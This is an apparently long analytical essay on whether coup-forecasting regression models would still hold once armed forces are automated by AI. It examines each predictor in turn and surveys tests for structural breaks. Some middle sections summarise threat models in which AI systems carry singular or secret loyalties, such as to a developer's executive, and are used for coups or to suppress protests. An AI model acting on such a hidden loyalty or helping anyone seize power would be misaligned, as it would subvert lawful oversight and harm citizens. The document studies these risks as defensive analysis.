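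Automation would weaken the coefficient under any of these explanations. Whatever makes an old regime safe, whether habit, learning or a sturdy officer corps, developed around human forces. If a government with a 150-year-old constitution replaces its soldiers with machines, the regime is still 150 years old in the data, but the arrangements that determine whether a coup succeeds are new. Automation might also make young regimes safer, because a ruler who took power last year could buy the kind of loyal force that Asad needed years to assemble.

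A recent coup usually signals a higher risk of another. A successful one shows officers that their colleagues can be won over, and the new ruler has had little time to build defences. But a coup attempt also gives the ruler a reason to reorganise the army. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators split up their security forces when doing so might provoke the army to retaliate, and starts from the idea that timing is essential. If rulers use the weeks after a failed coup to replace unreliable units with machines, a recent failed coup could come to predict lower risk.

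Coups that exploit software could also spread differently from earlier ones. If someone seizes an automated force through a flaw in its controls, every country with the same system is at risk until the supplier fixes the flaw, after which the method no longer works anywhere. The effect of a recent coup on the risk in other countries might therefore be large for a month and close to zero for the rest of the year, and a yearly dataset would average the two.

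### Rival armed units and military pay

In Quinlivan's account, the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria coup-proofed their regimes by building an armed force parallel to the regular army. They also filled critical posts through family, ethnic and religious ties, set up overlapping security agencies that watched the army and each other, encouraged professional expertise in the regular army, and paid for all of it.

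A ruler who relies on such ties can arm only as many people as the trusted group contains. Quinlivan calls these groups "communities of trust". About 14% of Iraqis were men aged 20 to 39, so a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 soldiers of that age, even if every man in that age group serves. Syria's Alawites, a religious minority making up 12% of the population, could supply at most 13.7 men of that age per 1,000 inhabitants of the country. That is more than the United States' police force, which has slightly more than two officers per 1,000 people, but less than the 20 security force members per 1,000 that a country in internal conflict may need, as Ulster did.

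Automation could remove this limit even if some human operators remained. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1% of Iraq's population, so by the same arithmetic it had roughly 0.14 men of that age per 1,000 inhabitants. If machines let each of them do the work of 14 people, the tribe could police an orderly country by itself. Each would have to do the work of about 144 to reach the Ulster level. The figures of 14 and 144 extend Quinlivan's method and do not come from him.

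De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d’état*, studied security forces across countries and over time, together with sixteen individual cases. She found that coups were less likely to succeed where rival units existed, mainly because some soldiers then had a reason to resist, and less because forces had difficulty coordinating. Rival units were not associated with fewer coup attempts, and creating a new one raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020), her later book, attributes that increase to resentment in the regular army.

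An automated guard would probably provoke the same resentment, perhaps more, since it threatens officers' jobs as well as their influence. De Bruin's finding about new units is therefore a reason to expect higher risk while a ruler introduces automated forces, even if they make him safer later. Her explanation of why coups fail, that guards resist because they would lose their position under a new ruler, applies less easily to machines, which resist only if someone has designed or ordered them to. Plotters can't use promises to win over machines that do resist. Matthews, using data on 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, finds that coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader, and that presidential guards make capture less likely. Automated guards that stayed loyal would presumably make capture even less likely.

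The number of rival units also reflects how worried a ruler is. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, cites Belkin and Schofer's finding that regimes at higher risk of a coup have more of these units, and a later study that found more of them in authoritarian regimes. The coefficient therefore mixes the effect of the units with the fear that led rulers to create them. If machines made such units cheap, rulers with little to fear might acquire them too, for border defence or to save money. A new unit would then be weaker evidence of coup danger, and the coefficient would change even if officers reacted to rival units as before. This closely resembles Lucas's own case, with the ruler's purchasing habits as the policy regime.

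Military pay raises the same problem. Higher pay gives soldiers more to lose if a coup fails, but rulers may also raise pay because they fear one. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states funded by oil and similar revenue can use it to keep the loyalty of the military and other powerful groups. Automation would leave fewer people whose loyalty a ruler had to buy, but those who remained, such as people with access to the control systems, might be able to demand a great deal.

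The usual data would also become misleading. Pay records are scarce, so researchers often use military spending per soldier instead. Suppose a country spends $2 billion a year on an army of 100,000, or $20,000 per soldier. It then dismisses half the soldiers and spends the savings on machines. Spending per soldier doubles to $40,000, although nobody has had a raise. A model that treats this as higher pay would forecast a lower risk of a coup, even though 50,000 soldiers have just lost their jobs.

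### Democracy and the expectation that soldiers will refuse

The most detailed case for a large change comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that mature democracies rarely have military coups, or even attempts, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter therefore has to persuade people who will probably refuse. If machines could fully replace soldiers, a plotter might not need to persuade anyone.

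Forethought describes three ways AI could weaken this protection. With singular loyalty, automated forces or officials openly obey one person, for example because a head of state insists that military systems follow the commander-in-chief. With secret loyalty, the systems appear to serve the state but covertly serve someone else, most plausibly an executive at the company that built them. With exclusive access, only a few people can use the most capable AI, which gives them an advantage in planning, persuasion and cyber operations over everyone who might stop them. Singular loyalty mainly helps people who already hold office, while secret loyalty could help an outsider.

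The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared, including robots that can do everything a soldier does. No country has ever had an army of this kind, so the argument rests on a proposed mechanism, illustrated with invented scenarios. The historical claim is plausible, but mature democracies are also rich and have old regimes, and a regression based on so few coups cannot reliably show which of these features protects them.

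This point affects which coefficient a forecaster should adjust. Country B, the rich old democracy from earlier, had a risk of 0.06% in Baker and colleagues' equation. Setting its democracy term to zero raises the risk only to 0.09%, while treating its 150-year-old regime as if it were five years old raises it to about 1%. If Forethought is right about soldiers' loyalty, most of the effect of that loyalty must be in the coefficients for regime age and perhaps income, because the democracy coefficient is too small to account for it.

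Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about security forces without assuming that anyone plans a coup. They describe two ways police and soldiers keep a government in check. If it treats them or their communities too badly, they can overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole organisations. Automation weakens both checks, and competition between states gives governments a reason to automate even if they don't want to escape these checks.

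Coup models measure part of the security forces' check on a ruler, since a coup attempt is one way to use it. A ruler protected by machines might face almost no risk of a coup because the people who once restrained him have lost the means to remove him. A fall in predicted risk therefore does not by itself show that the country is becoming freer or better governed.

### Replies to the case for a large change

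Forethought recommends that governments and companies build AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Such systems might be more dependable than human soldiers, who, on Singh's account, join a coup when they think it is winning. A machine that reliably followed the law would not change sides for that reason. But coups often involve a dispute about what the law is. A president who claims emergency powers may have a legal argument, and his own AI systems could help him write it. According to Forethought, military AI systems in 2025 were designed only to follow instructions, and their human operators were responsible for obeying the law.

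Refusing to take part in a coup is also different from stopping it. In Davidson's 10% example, the coup would succeed even if the other 90% of the systems refused unlawful orders, because nothing would oppose it. A rule requiring machines to stay out of domestic politics might prevent them from defending the government as well as from joining a coup. Forethought tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leaving human soldiers to deal with any human uprising, which would work only if the country kept enough soldiers.

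Buying from several suppliers might have the same effect as keeping rival armed units. If one company's machines were secretly loyal to its chief executive, another company's machines could resist. Davidson gives a similar reason why arms manufacturers have not, to his knowledge, staged coups with their own weapons. They need soldiers to operate the weapons, and several manufacturers would have to collude. De Bruin's results suggest that a mixture of suppliers would make coups less likely to succeed but might not make attempts less common. The comparison fails if the suppliers all use AI from the same developer, because all their products could then share one hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore wants different AI projects involved, as well as different manufacturers.

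Machines also need people to repair, fuel and supply them, and these people can refuse as soldiers can. This objection is strong as long as automation is partial. Forethought avoids it by assuming that robots can eventually do the physical work too. Even before then, a refusal by technicians would usually take effect more slowly than one by soldiers, because a unit may keep operating for weeks after its mechanics go on strike, while soldiers who refuse to march can end a coup the same day. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned power to a more democratic one because of widespread dissatisfaction. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, a coup would still count as a success if a slow refusal of this kind brought the new government down after the first week.

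Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and concludes that partial automation might be enough for a coup. A sceptic could conclude instead that if a few battalions were already enough, the number of participants was never the main obstacle, and reducing it further may not matter much.

Both conclusions can be right, for different countries. Where officers have often staged coups, plotters can already find a few willing battalions, and the rest of the army often stands aside, so automation removes only a small obstacle. In a mature democracy, plotters struggle to find the first battalion, and they expect the others to resist. Machines could take the place of that first battalion, but the plotters would still have to deal with the rest of the army. If plotters can get control of automated forces, the risk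 should therefore rise proportionally more in countries that now look safe, and the predictors that distinguish them from dangerous ones should become less informative.

### Protest

Protest is a warning sign for coups because it makes soldiers decide whether to use force on a crowd and officers decide whether the leader is worth defending. In *Endgames*, Bou Nassif proposes a near-law that an autocracy cannot become a democracy while its armed forces remain united and loyal to the rulers. If he is right, protesters succeed only when part of the army stops supporting the dictator.

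Protest can also work against the plotters. Singh thinks street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. Orbach objects that civilian resistance played a large part in Turkey in 2016. The plotters took over a major television station and announced their victory, which is roughly what plotters should do if Singh is right. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the plotters' tanks. It is hard to say how much of the coup's failure was due to the crowds and how much to Erdoğan's survival, which also showed officers that the outcome was still open.

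The crews of those tanks could have driven into the crowd. Many soldiers will not do that, but a machine under the plotters' control might. Davidson argues that incumbents could use machines in the same way, since a president whose soldiers would not clear a protest could order drones to do it. Kulveit and colleagues add that surveillance could allow a state to predict unrest and break it up before it grows. If the incumbent controls the machines, large protests should become rarer, and those that occur should be less likely to split the army, because the president no longer has to ask soldiers to use force. Protest would then become a weaker warning of a coup. If a general controls the machines, protest could still give the general an excuse to act.

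### Income and growth

Income per head is the predictor furthest from any single decision. Officers in a rich country probably have more to lose from disorder and better prospects outside politics. Rulers who live on taxes also need a productive population, which gives them a reason to govern tolerably well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this incentive would weaken if AI systems produced most of a country's output, because the government could draw its revenue from AI profits and depend less on its citizens. The country would come to resemble an oil state, where national income can be high while ordinary people have little influence.

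Rich countries can probably afford to automate their forces first. If they do, income will become a proxy for automation, and its coefficient will include automation's effect on coup risk. Automation could raise or lower that risk, depending on who controls the machines. In a model with no variable for automation, the effect of income would appear to change even if income itself had the same effect as before.

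Growth has a more direct effect. A recession hurts officers and the public, which makes a plot easier to recruit for and justify. Automated weapons don't make people mind a recession less. But as the three-commander example showed, a crisis multiplies the risk by less when a plot needs fewer people, so the coefficient could shrink even if people were just as unhappy. Growth could also stop tracking living standards. If output rises because AI replaces workers, growth may be high while many people lose their jobs. Forethought expects such disruption to raise the risk of coups, but a model that contains only the growth rate would predict a lower risk.

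### Who controls the automated force

Coup attempts should become less likely if only the incumbent can command the machines, and more likely if a defence minister or a group of generals can. In the first case, the danger shifts to the incumbent seizing more power, which a forecast of coup attempts does not cover. If command requires several people to agree, or the machines reliably resist any illegal seizure of power, both plotters and incumbents could pose less risk.

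Automation can also shift control of the guards to different people. A president who buys automated guards to avoid depending on his generals may instead depend on the official who manages the guards' access codes or the company that updates their software. That official has the same opportunity to stage a coup as the commander of a human palace guard, and may need fewer accomplices.

The table below applies this reasoning to each predictor. The direction refers to the predictor's link with coup attempts as Powell and Thyne define them, on the log-odds scale, except in entries about coup success. "Weaker" means closer to zero.

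| Predictor and usual link | Whose choices it reflects | Proposed mechanism | What automation would change | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: lower risk | Officers, taxpayers, rulers | Officers have more to lose, and rulers need a productive population | Revenue depends less on citizens, and rich countries may automate first | Undetermined |
| Growth: lower risk | Officers and the public | Hard times make recruiting for a plot easier | Plots need fewer people, or find nobody to recruit | Same sign, probably weaker |
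| Regime age: lower risk | Officers and rulers | Officers expect colleagues to defend the regime, rulers learn, and fragile regimes disappear | New forces replace those that kept the regime safe | Weaker |
| Democracy: lower risk | Soldiers and officers | Plotters expect soldiers to refuse | Machines refuse only if someone builds them to | Weaker if one person commands them, possibly stronger if they uphold the law |
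| Recent coups: higher risk | Officers and the new or surviving ruler | Success encourages imitators, while failure leads to purges | Rulers may automate after a scare, and suppliers may fix the flaw that plotters used | Undetermined |
| Protest: higher risk | Citizens, soldiers and officers | Orders to use force divide the army | Machines can disperse crowds | Weaker if the incumbent commands them, otherwise undetermined |
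| Military pay: lower risk | Rulers and soldiers | Pay gives soldiers something to lose | Fewer people need paying, and spending per soldier no longer tracks pay | Weaker |
| Rival armed units: no fewer attempts, but fewer successes | Rulers, guards and regular officers | Guards resist coups, while regular officers resent the guards | Rulers no longer need a large trusted community | New units still provoke attempts; success depends on who commands them |

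### Which coefficients are likely to hold

Economic growth is the predictor most likely to keep its sign, because its effect comes from people's reaction to hard times, which automated weapons don't replace. The size of its coefficient is less secure, and even the sign would be in doubt if growth no longer raised most people's incomes. New rival units should also keep provoking coup attempts for some time, because regular officers resent them and will still be there while automation is under way. This effect would disappear only when those officers no longer commanded enough force to act on their resentment.

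Regime age is the predictor whose coefficient is most likely to change, and the change would have the largest effect on forecasts for rich democracies. The coefficient should weaken no matter who controls the machines, because old regimes would lose the benefit of a tested army if plotters gained control, and young regimes would acquire unusually loyal forces if incumbents did. Military pay should also become a weaker predictor, partly because spending per soldier would no longer measure it. Protest should lose much of its value as a warning if incumbents can disperse crowds without soldiers. The number of rival units should also become much less useful for predicting whether a coup will succeed, since a count of units does not show who commands them.

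Democracy's effect on coup risk is also likely to change, but the direction is harder to predict. If presidents and prime ministers obtain forces that obey them personally, democracies lose the protection of soldiers who can refuse orders. But democracies could become safer relative to autocracies if legislatures and courts insist on divided command and on machines that uphold the law, since autocrats have little reason to accept such limits.

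The effects of income and recent coups are undetermined. The effect of income depends on whether rich countries automate first and whom they put in command. The effect of recent coups depends on whether the next ruler to survive an attempt replaces officers with machines, and on how quickly suppliers fix the weaknesses the attempt exposes.

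## Testing whether the coefficients have changed before

Nobody can yet observe how automated forces affect the coefficients in a coup model. But armies, governments and foreign powers have changed a good deal since 1950, and a researcher can check whether the coefficients changed with them. If the coefficients did change, there is less reason to expect them to hold under AI. Economists have several tests for such changes, but these were mostly designed for long series of economic figures, and coups are so rare that the tests can miss large changes.

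### A change that the equation already contains

The equation that Baker and colleagues published for coup attempts shows signs of change before anyone runs a test. Its year coefficient of −0.0139 lowers the weighted sum by 0.83 over sixty years. For Country A, the poor country with a five-year-old regime, the sum is −0.71 in 1960 and −1.54 in 2020. The risk of an attempt therefore falls from about 24% to about 6%. (Both figures are illustrations, not Baker and colleagues' own.)

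The two forecasts differ only in the year. The forecasters Lucas described adjusted the constant after a run of errors, and a year term does much the same thing automatically by moving the constant along a straight line. It would fit a gradual decline, but it could also be approximating a sudden drop at some date.

The size of the decline is uncertain. If the 2020 risk is held at 6%, the 95% confidence interval for the year coefficient allows a 1960 risk from 17% to 33%. The estimate also depends on the version of the model. With the year as the only predictor, the coefficient is −0.00423, less than a third as large as in the fuller version, and the average country's risk falls only from about 9.5% to 5.9%. The fuller version leaves out more than half of the country-years because of missing data, and the published results don't show how much of the gap between the two estimates comes from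 the missing data and how much from the added predictors.

Baker and colleagues' main coefficients barely change from one specification to another, but that doesn't show that they are stable over time. Even the version with a separate constant for each decade used the same coefficients on income, growth and the other variables in every decade. To test whether those coefficients changed, a researcher has to let them differ between periods.

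### Breaks at known and unknown dates

A structural break is a lasting change in a model's coefficients at some date. The oldest of the standard tests, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires the researcher to name the date in advance. The researcher estimates the model three times: on the years before the date, on the years after it, and on all years together. For a probit, the comparison is

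$$LR = 2\left[\ln L_{\text{before}} + \ln L_{\text{after}} - \ln L_{\text{all}}\right]$$

where each $L$ is the likelihood, the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded history. Two sets of coefficients always fit at least as well as one, so $LR$ cannot be negative. If nothing changed and both periods are long enough, it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each coefficient that the researcher allows to change. With six coefficients, it exceeds 12.6 only 5% of the time by chance.

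The date of a suspected break in the coefficients has to come from outside the coup data. A researcher who notices that coups became rarer after some year, then tests for a break in that year, will find one too easily. The end of the Cold War is a better candidate because historians can date it without looking at coups. There is also reason to expect a change then, because the United States and the Soviet Union had backed both rulers and plotters. Once that support shrank, an officer considering a coup during a recession faced different prospects from an officer in the same position ten years earlier. A break in 1991 would therefore be a precedent for what Lucas described. But a test at that date can't separate the effect of lost foreign support from the effects of other changes around the same time, such as the spread of elections and the addition of new states to the data.

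If the researcher has no particular date in mind, they can compute the statistic for every possible year and take the largest value. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) shows how to judge that value for a wide class of models. The threshold must be higher than for a date chosen in advance, because the largest of many statistics is bigger than a typical one. Hansen (2012), in the lectures *Structural Breaks*, gives a 1% threshold of 26.7 for seven coefficients. The threshold would be 18.5 if the date were chosen in advance.

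The search for a break has to leave out both ends of the record, because a break there would make one of the two periods too short to estimate the coefficients. Hansen recommends leaving out 15% at each end. In coup data from 1950 to 2021, that restricts the search to roughly 1960 to 2010. By the same rule, researchers could not search for a break in 2026 until the data ran to about 2039.

Changes in the predictors can also produce a false alarm. Andrews's thresholds assume that the predictors behave the same way throughout, and Hansen found that a shift in their average or volatility distorts the test. This is a serious problem for coup models, because democracy scores rose in many countries around 1990. Hansen tested a forecasting equation for American output from 1960 to 2011, and the standard thresholds gave a p-value of 0.008, apparently strong evidence of a break. When he instead compared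 the result with simulations that used the actual predictors and had no break, the p-value rose to 0.106, so the evidence largely disappeared. The simulation method requires errors that are uncorrelated over time, which is doubtful for coups because one attempt often follows another.

Averaging the test statistic over all the candidate dates, instead of using its largest value, can help detect small changes. According to the manual for Stata, a statistics package, tests that average have much more power than tests that use the largest value, and averaging works best when the change is small.

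The latest years are the most important for AI. Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test that can work with only one observation after the suspected change. Applied to coups, it would measure how badly the old equation fits the last five years, then do the same for every earlier five-year stretch. The p-value is the share of earlier stretches that the equation fits at least as badly. Chow also had a test for short final periods, but it requires normally distributed errors, which a 0-or-1 outcome cannot have.

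Andrews's version avoids that requirement, but the sixty-seven earlier years contain only thirteen separate five-year periods for comparison. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* points out that such tests are not consistent, so the chance of detecting a real change does not approach certainty even as the record grows.

### Several breaks

Coup behaviour may have changed more than once, for example after decolonisation and again after the Cold War. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron devised the standard method for this case, which Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, review. In a linear regression with $m$ breaks, the outcome in period $j$ is

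$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t, \qquad T_{j-1} < t \le T_j$$

The coefficients $\beta$ stay the same throughout, while $\delta_j$ takes a new value after each break date $T_j$. The method chooses the dates that minimise the sum of squared errors over the whole record. This search is feasible because 72 years contain only 2,628 unbroken stretches, and a computer can fit each one and then find the best combination.

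The researcher decides which coefficients go into $\delta$. Holding some coefficients fixed makes the estimates more precise and the tests more powerful, provided those coefficients are in fact constant. The previous section's reasoning about automation could guide that choice. For example, a researcher might fix the growth coefficient and let the coefficients on regime age and military pay change.

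Each period must have a minimum length, and the method works best when the changes are large. It can also leave the date of a break very uncertain. In Hansen's example, the best estimate for the break in the output equation is the end of 1980. One way of computing a 90% interval gives 1979 to 1982, and another gives 1981 to 2011. A coup researcher with a thirty-year interval could not match the break to any particular change in how armies work.

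The theory that Casini and Perron survey is for linear models, so applying it to coups means either fitting a straight line to the probability or adapting the method. Changes in a probit's coefficients are also hard to interpret, because each coefficient measures a predictor's influence relative to the influence of everything unobserved. If officers' private motives became twice as variable, every coefficient would halve, even if income and growth affected officers as much as before. If all the coefficients shrank by the same proportion, a researcher should suspect that unobserved motives became more variable before concluding that officers respond differently to each predictor.

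These tests also look for changes that happen on the same date in every country. That may suit the end of the Cold War, but governments will automate their forces at different times, if at all. If only a third of the countries have changed, the worldwide coefficient moves by only about a third of the change in those countries. Counting years from the date when each country began to automate would be better, although governments may keep that date secret.

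### How large a change the coup record could hide

The published standard errors can be used to estimate how much a coefficient could change without a test detecting it. If a researcher split Baker and colleagues' data into two equally informative halves, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates of a coefficient would be about twice the published standard error. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if it were at least 3.9 times the published standard error. The last two columns below are calculated this way.

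| Predictor | Published coefficient | Standard error | Smallest significant difference between halves | Difference as a share of the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log income | −0.179 | 0.0250 | 0.098 | 55% |
| Growth | −1.425 | 0.354 | 1.39 | 97% |
| Regime age | −0.00623 | 0.00182 | 0.0071 | 115% |
| Polity score | −0.0106 | 0.00464 | 0.018 | 172% |

This test could detect a change much smaller than the coefficient itself only for income. If regime age had its published effect in the first half of the record and none in the second, the test would miss the change about 60% of the time. Regime age is the predictor that automation seems most likely to weaken, so a finding that its coefficient has been stable would provide little reassurance.

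The calculation favors the test by assuming a known date of change that splits the information evenly. The threshold is higher if the date is unknown, and a date near the end of the record leaves few coups after it. The small number of coups limits the test, so adding many more coup-free country-years from stable countries would barely help.

### When forecasts get worse

A forecaster may care less about individual coefficients than about whether the forecasts are still accurate. *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (Giacomini and Rossi 2009) defines a breakdown as forecasting performance significantly worse than the model's fit to the data used to estimate it. To test for one, a researcher makes a series of out-of-sample forecasts, subtracts the model's average error in the estimation data from each new error, and tests whether the average difference is above zero. The researcher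 doesn't have to specify a break date but does need a long series of forecasts and a measure of error.

When events are rare, a few cases largely determine that measure. Suppose a model gives each of 161 countries a 2% risk every year, and its error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a coup, 0 for none). The average error is 0.006 in a year with one coup and 0.030 in a year with five. Both years are unremarkable if three coups a year is normal, yet the error is almost five times as large in the second. A real decline in the model's accuracy would have to last for many years to be distinguishable from this ordinary variation.

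Giacomini and Rossi found that Phillips-curve forecasts of American inflation broke down, and linked the breakdown to inflation volatility and to changes in how the Federal Reserve responded to the economy. This is close to Lucas's own example. It suggests that a change of policy can make forecasts less accurate in practice, though the statistical link does not prove that people changed their decision rules as Lucas described.

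A change in coefficients does not always make forecasts worse, and forecasts can get worse without one. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, shows this with some simple algebra. Suppose an outcome equals $\beta x + \varepsilon$, with $x$ and $\varepsilon$ independent and averaging zero, and a forecaster's model leaves out $x$. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \beta^2 \sigma_x^2$$

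where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of $\varepsilon$ and $x$. If $\beta$ rises while $x$ becomes less variable, the error can stay the same. If $\beta$ is constant but $x$ becomes more variable, the error rises. Rossi concludes that people interested in forecasting performance should test that performance and not the coefficients.

The coefficients still matter for judging how well a coup model will forecast under AI, because two changes that cancelled out in the past may not cancel out once armies automate. Rossi also cites Francis Diebold's argument that tests on the estimation data may work better for examining a particular feature of a model, such as whether its coefficients are stable.

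The best evidence that political forecasts deteriorate comes from a model of political instability, a broader outcome than coups. Goldstone and others (2010), in *A global model for forecasting political instability*, predicted crises including the onset of civil wars and the collapse of democratic government. The model's four predictors were the type of regime, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring countries and state discrimination against minorities. They reported that it distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy. The type of regime was the strongest predictor, and partial democracies with factional politics were at particular risk.

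Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, measured how well this model predicted in different periods and found that its performance varied substantially. It peaked between 1995 and 2004, the years Goldstone and others had used to test it on new data, and was relatively poor afterwards. They found that the Arab uprisings of 2011 did not fully account for the decline. The model was likely to miss those uprisings because they broke out in autocracies and it gave most weight to partial democracies.

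They found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings and in a model of the onset and continuation of armed conflict. Erica Chenoweth, one of the four authors, had co-written the model of nonviolent uprisings, so she was criticizing her own work as well as that of others. Coup forecasters therefore have strong reason not to rely on a single test period. Goldstone and others followed good practice by testing their model on data that had not been used to build it, and the test still overstated how well the model would do later.

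Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. That may well be right, but Rossi's examples show why falling accuracy does not establish it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a quarter of countries have a 10% yearly risk of crisis, the rest have a 1% risk, and a model assigns every country to the correct group. Given a random country that had a crisis and one that did not, the model ranks the first as riskier 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Now suppose most of the risky countries become safe, leaving only 2% of all countries in the 10% group. The share of correct rankings falls to 58%, although the risk within each group is unchanged and the model still classifies every country correctly. Performance could also fall because the mix of crises changed, or because the early test period happened to be easy to predict.

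Governments may also have acted on the warning signs. Rossi mentions that a reduced-form model may similarly fail to predict inflation if policymakers set out to remove every predictable movement in it. If rulers learned to raise officers' pay in every recession, recessions would stop predicting coups, even though a recession would still tempt officers who got no raise as much as before. The decline that Bowlsby and colleagues documented shows that old relationships can lose their predictive value, but it does not show whether officers, rulers or protesters changed their behaviour.

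### Super exogeneity

A more direct test of the Lucas critique has to connect a change in a coefficient to a change in policy. *Exogeneity* (1983), by Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard, introduced the concept of super exogeneity, which makes such a test possible. A predictor is super exogenous if researchers can estimate its coefficient properly without also modelling how the predictor comes about, and if the coefficient stays the same when the process that generates the predictor changes. In Lucas's notation, the second condition means that a change in $\lambda$, the policy regime, does not change $\theta$.

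To run the test, the researcher models how the predictor changes over time, looks for breaks in that process, and adds those breaks to the main equation. If the breaks help to predict the outcome even after the equation accounts for the predictor, the predictor's coefficient is not invariant to the policy change behind the breaks.

A coup-proofing example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a presidential guard always cuts the yearly risk of a coup by a fifth, from 10% to 8% in a dangerous country and from 2% to 1.6% in a safe one. One country in five is dangerous. At first, guards are expensive, so 80% of dangerous countries have one but only 10% of safe ones do. Then machines make guards cheap, and 80% of both groups have one.

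| | Expensive guards | Cheap guards |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a guard | 24% | 80% |
| Average risk with a guard | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Average risk without a guard | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Risk with a guard divided by risk without | 2.4 | 0.8 |

A regression on the first period would suggest that guards more than double the risk of a coup, while one on the second period would suggest that they reduce it. Officers behave the same way in both periods, and a guard has the same effect on them. The sign reversed only because rulers changed their rule for buying guards. With enough data, a test for super exogeneity would detect the failure, because the coup equation shifts when the purchasing rule does.

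With real data, the first step would be an equation for the ruler's purchases:

$$P_{ct} = \pi_0 + \pi_1 P_{c,t-1} + \pi_2 w_{c,t-1} + \pi_3 B_{ct} + v_{ct}$$

Here $P$ is a measure of coup-proofing, such as the number of rival armed units. The variables in $w$ might include past coup attempts, wars, oil revenue and a change of ruler. $B$ switches from 0 to 1 when a country's purchasing pattern breaks, and $v$ is what the equation leaves unexplained. The researcher then adds the break to the coup equation:

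$$I_{ct} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{c,t-1} + \gamma P_{c,t-1} + \delta_1 B_{c,t-1} + \delta_2 \left(B_{c,t-1} \times P_{c,t-1}\right)$$

If the coefficients are invariant, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are both zero. If $\delta_2$ is nonzero, the link between coup-proofing and coup risk changed when rulers changed how they protect themselves. If only $\delta_1$ is nonzero, the level of risk changed, perhaps because the break coincided with some other danger.

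The first condition for super exogeneity will usually fail, because a ruler who senses a plot buys guards for reasons that no dataset records. The researcher can check by adding the unexplained part of the purchases, $v_{c,t-1}$, to the coup equation. If it helps to predict coups, something unmeasured is affecting both purchases and coups. This check requires at least one variable that affects purchases but has no other connection to coups. A foreign donor's decision to fund guards in several countries at once might qualify, but a president's decision to set up a guard the month after a failed coup would not, because the danger caused the purchase.

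Baker and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is real. In their preferred model, regimes with more coup-proofing are weaker. When they simulated raising coup-proofing by one standard deviation in every country, the number of successful coups rose from 173 to about 200, out of the same 398 coup-years. They suggest that coup-proofing is a symptom of weakness, which governments in danger adopt to compensate. This is more sensible than reading the result literally, which would imply that rulers should dismantle their defences.

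A test on coup attempts would probably be inconclusive. When Baker and colleagues added coup-proofing to the attempts equation, its coefficient was −0.013 with a standard error of 0.044, which is too imprecise to show whether coup-proofing raises or lowers the risk. A test of whether such a coefficient changed would have very little power. The effect on coup success is clearer, but it can be estimated only from the few hundred country-years with an attempt, and only those near a break in purchases provide much evidence about whether the coefficient changed.

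### What a passed test can show about AI

Passing all of these tests would count in a coup model's favor, because the years since 1950 include the end of the Cold War and the spread of television, mobile phones and the internet. A growth coefficient that stayed roughly constant through those changes probably reflects something durable about how people react to hard times, and a researcher could extend it to a new communications technology with some confidence.

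The same record contains almost no evidence about replacing soldiers, because human soldiers were there throughout. This is Haavelmo's problem of a factor that has hardly varied. Passing a super exogeneity test on human guards would not settle the question either. It would show only that officers responded to rival units in the same way before and after rulers changed how they acquired those units, all of which were made up of people who could refuse an order.

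Nor can forecasters simply wait for the new data to reveal a change. Country B, the rich old democracy, had a yearly risk of about 0.06%. Suppose AI raises that risk tenfold, to 0.6%, in ten such countries. They would still have no coup in five years with probability

$$(1 - 0.006)^{50} \approx 0.74$$

if the years are independent of each other. Without any rise in risk, the probability of five quiet years is 97%. The two figures are so close that a quiet period is weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking a tenfold rise as likely as no rise would still put it at about 43% after five years without a coup. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one coup, the ten countries would need about fifty years at the higher risk.

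Coup-prone countries provide evidence only somewhat faster. Ten countries like Country A, each with a 6% annual risk, should have about three coup-years in total over five years. A researcher who wants to keep the false alarm rate below 5% would need to see at least seven before concluding that the risk had risen. If the risk doubled to 12%, the count would still fall short of seven about 61% of the time.

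A test that finds a change in the coefficients is more informative than one that finds none. If the coefficient on regime age shifted when the Cold War ended, a forecaster can hardly assume that it will stay the same when AI replaces human soldiers. The direction of the earlier shift would not predict the direction of the next one, because losing a foreign patron and losing human soldiers affect different choices. The finding would still justify wider ranges around any forecast that relies on the coefficient.

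## Judging whether automation is yet large enough to matter

The Lucas critique can be correct and still make little difference to a forecast. If automation has barely changed what officers expect of each other, the old coefficients are only slightly wrong, and discarding them would hurt a forecast more than keeping them. Economists have argued for decades about how large the effect is in monetary policy, where the data are far better than for coups. Their evidence can't show how much AI will change coup risk, but it helps forecasters judge when a change is too big to ignore.

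### Evidence that the effect is often small

Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas had attacked, soon replied that the critique mattered little in practice. The Keynesians argued that their models' parameters had stayed stable through the stagflation of the 1970s and its aftermath, as Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues recount.

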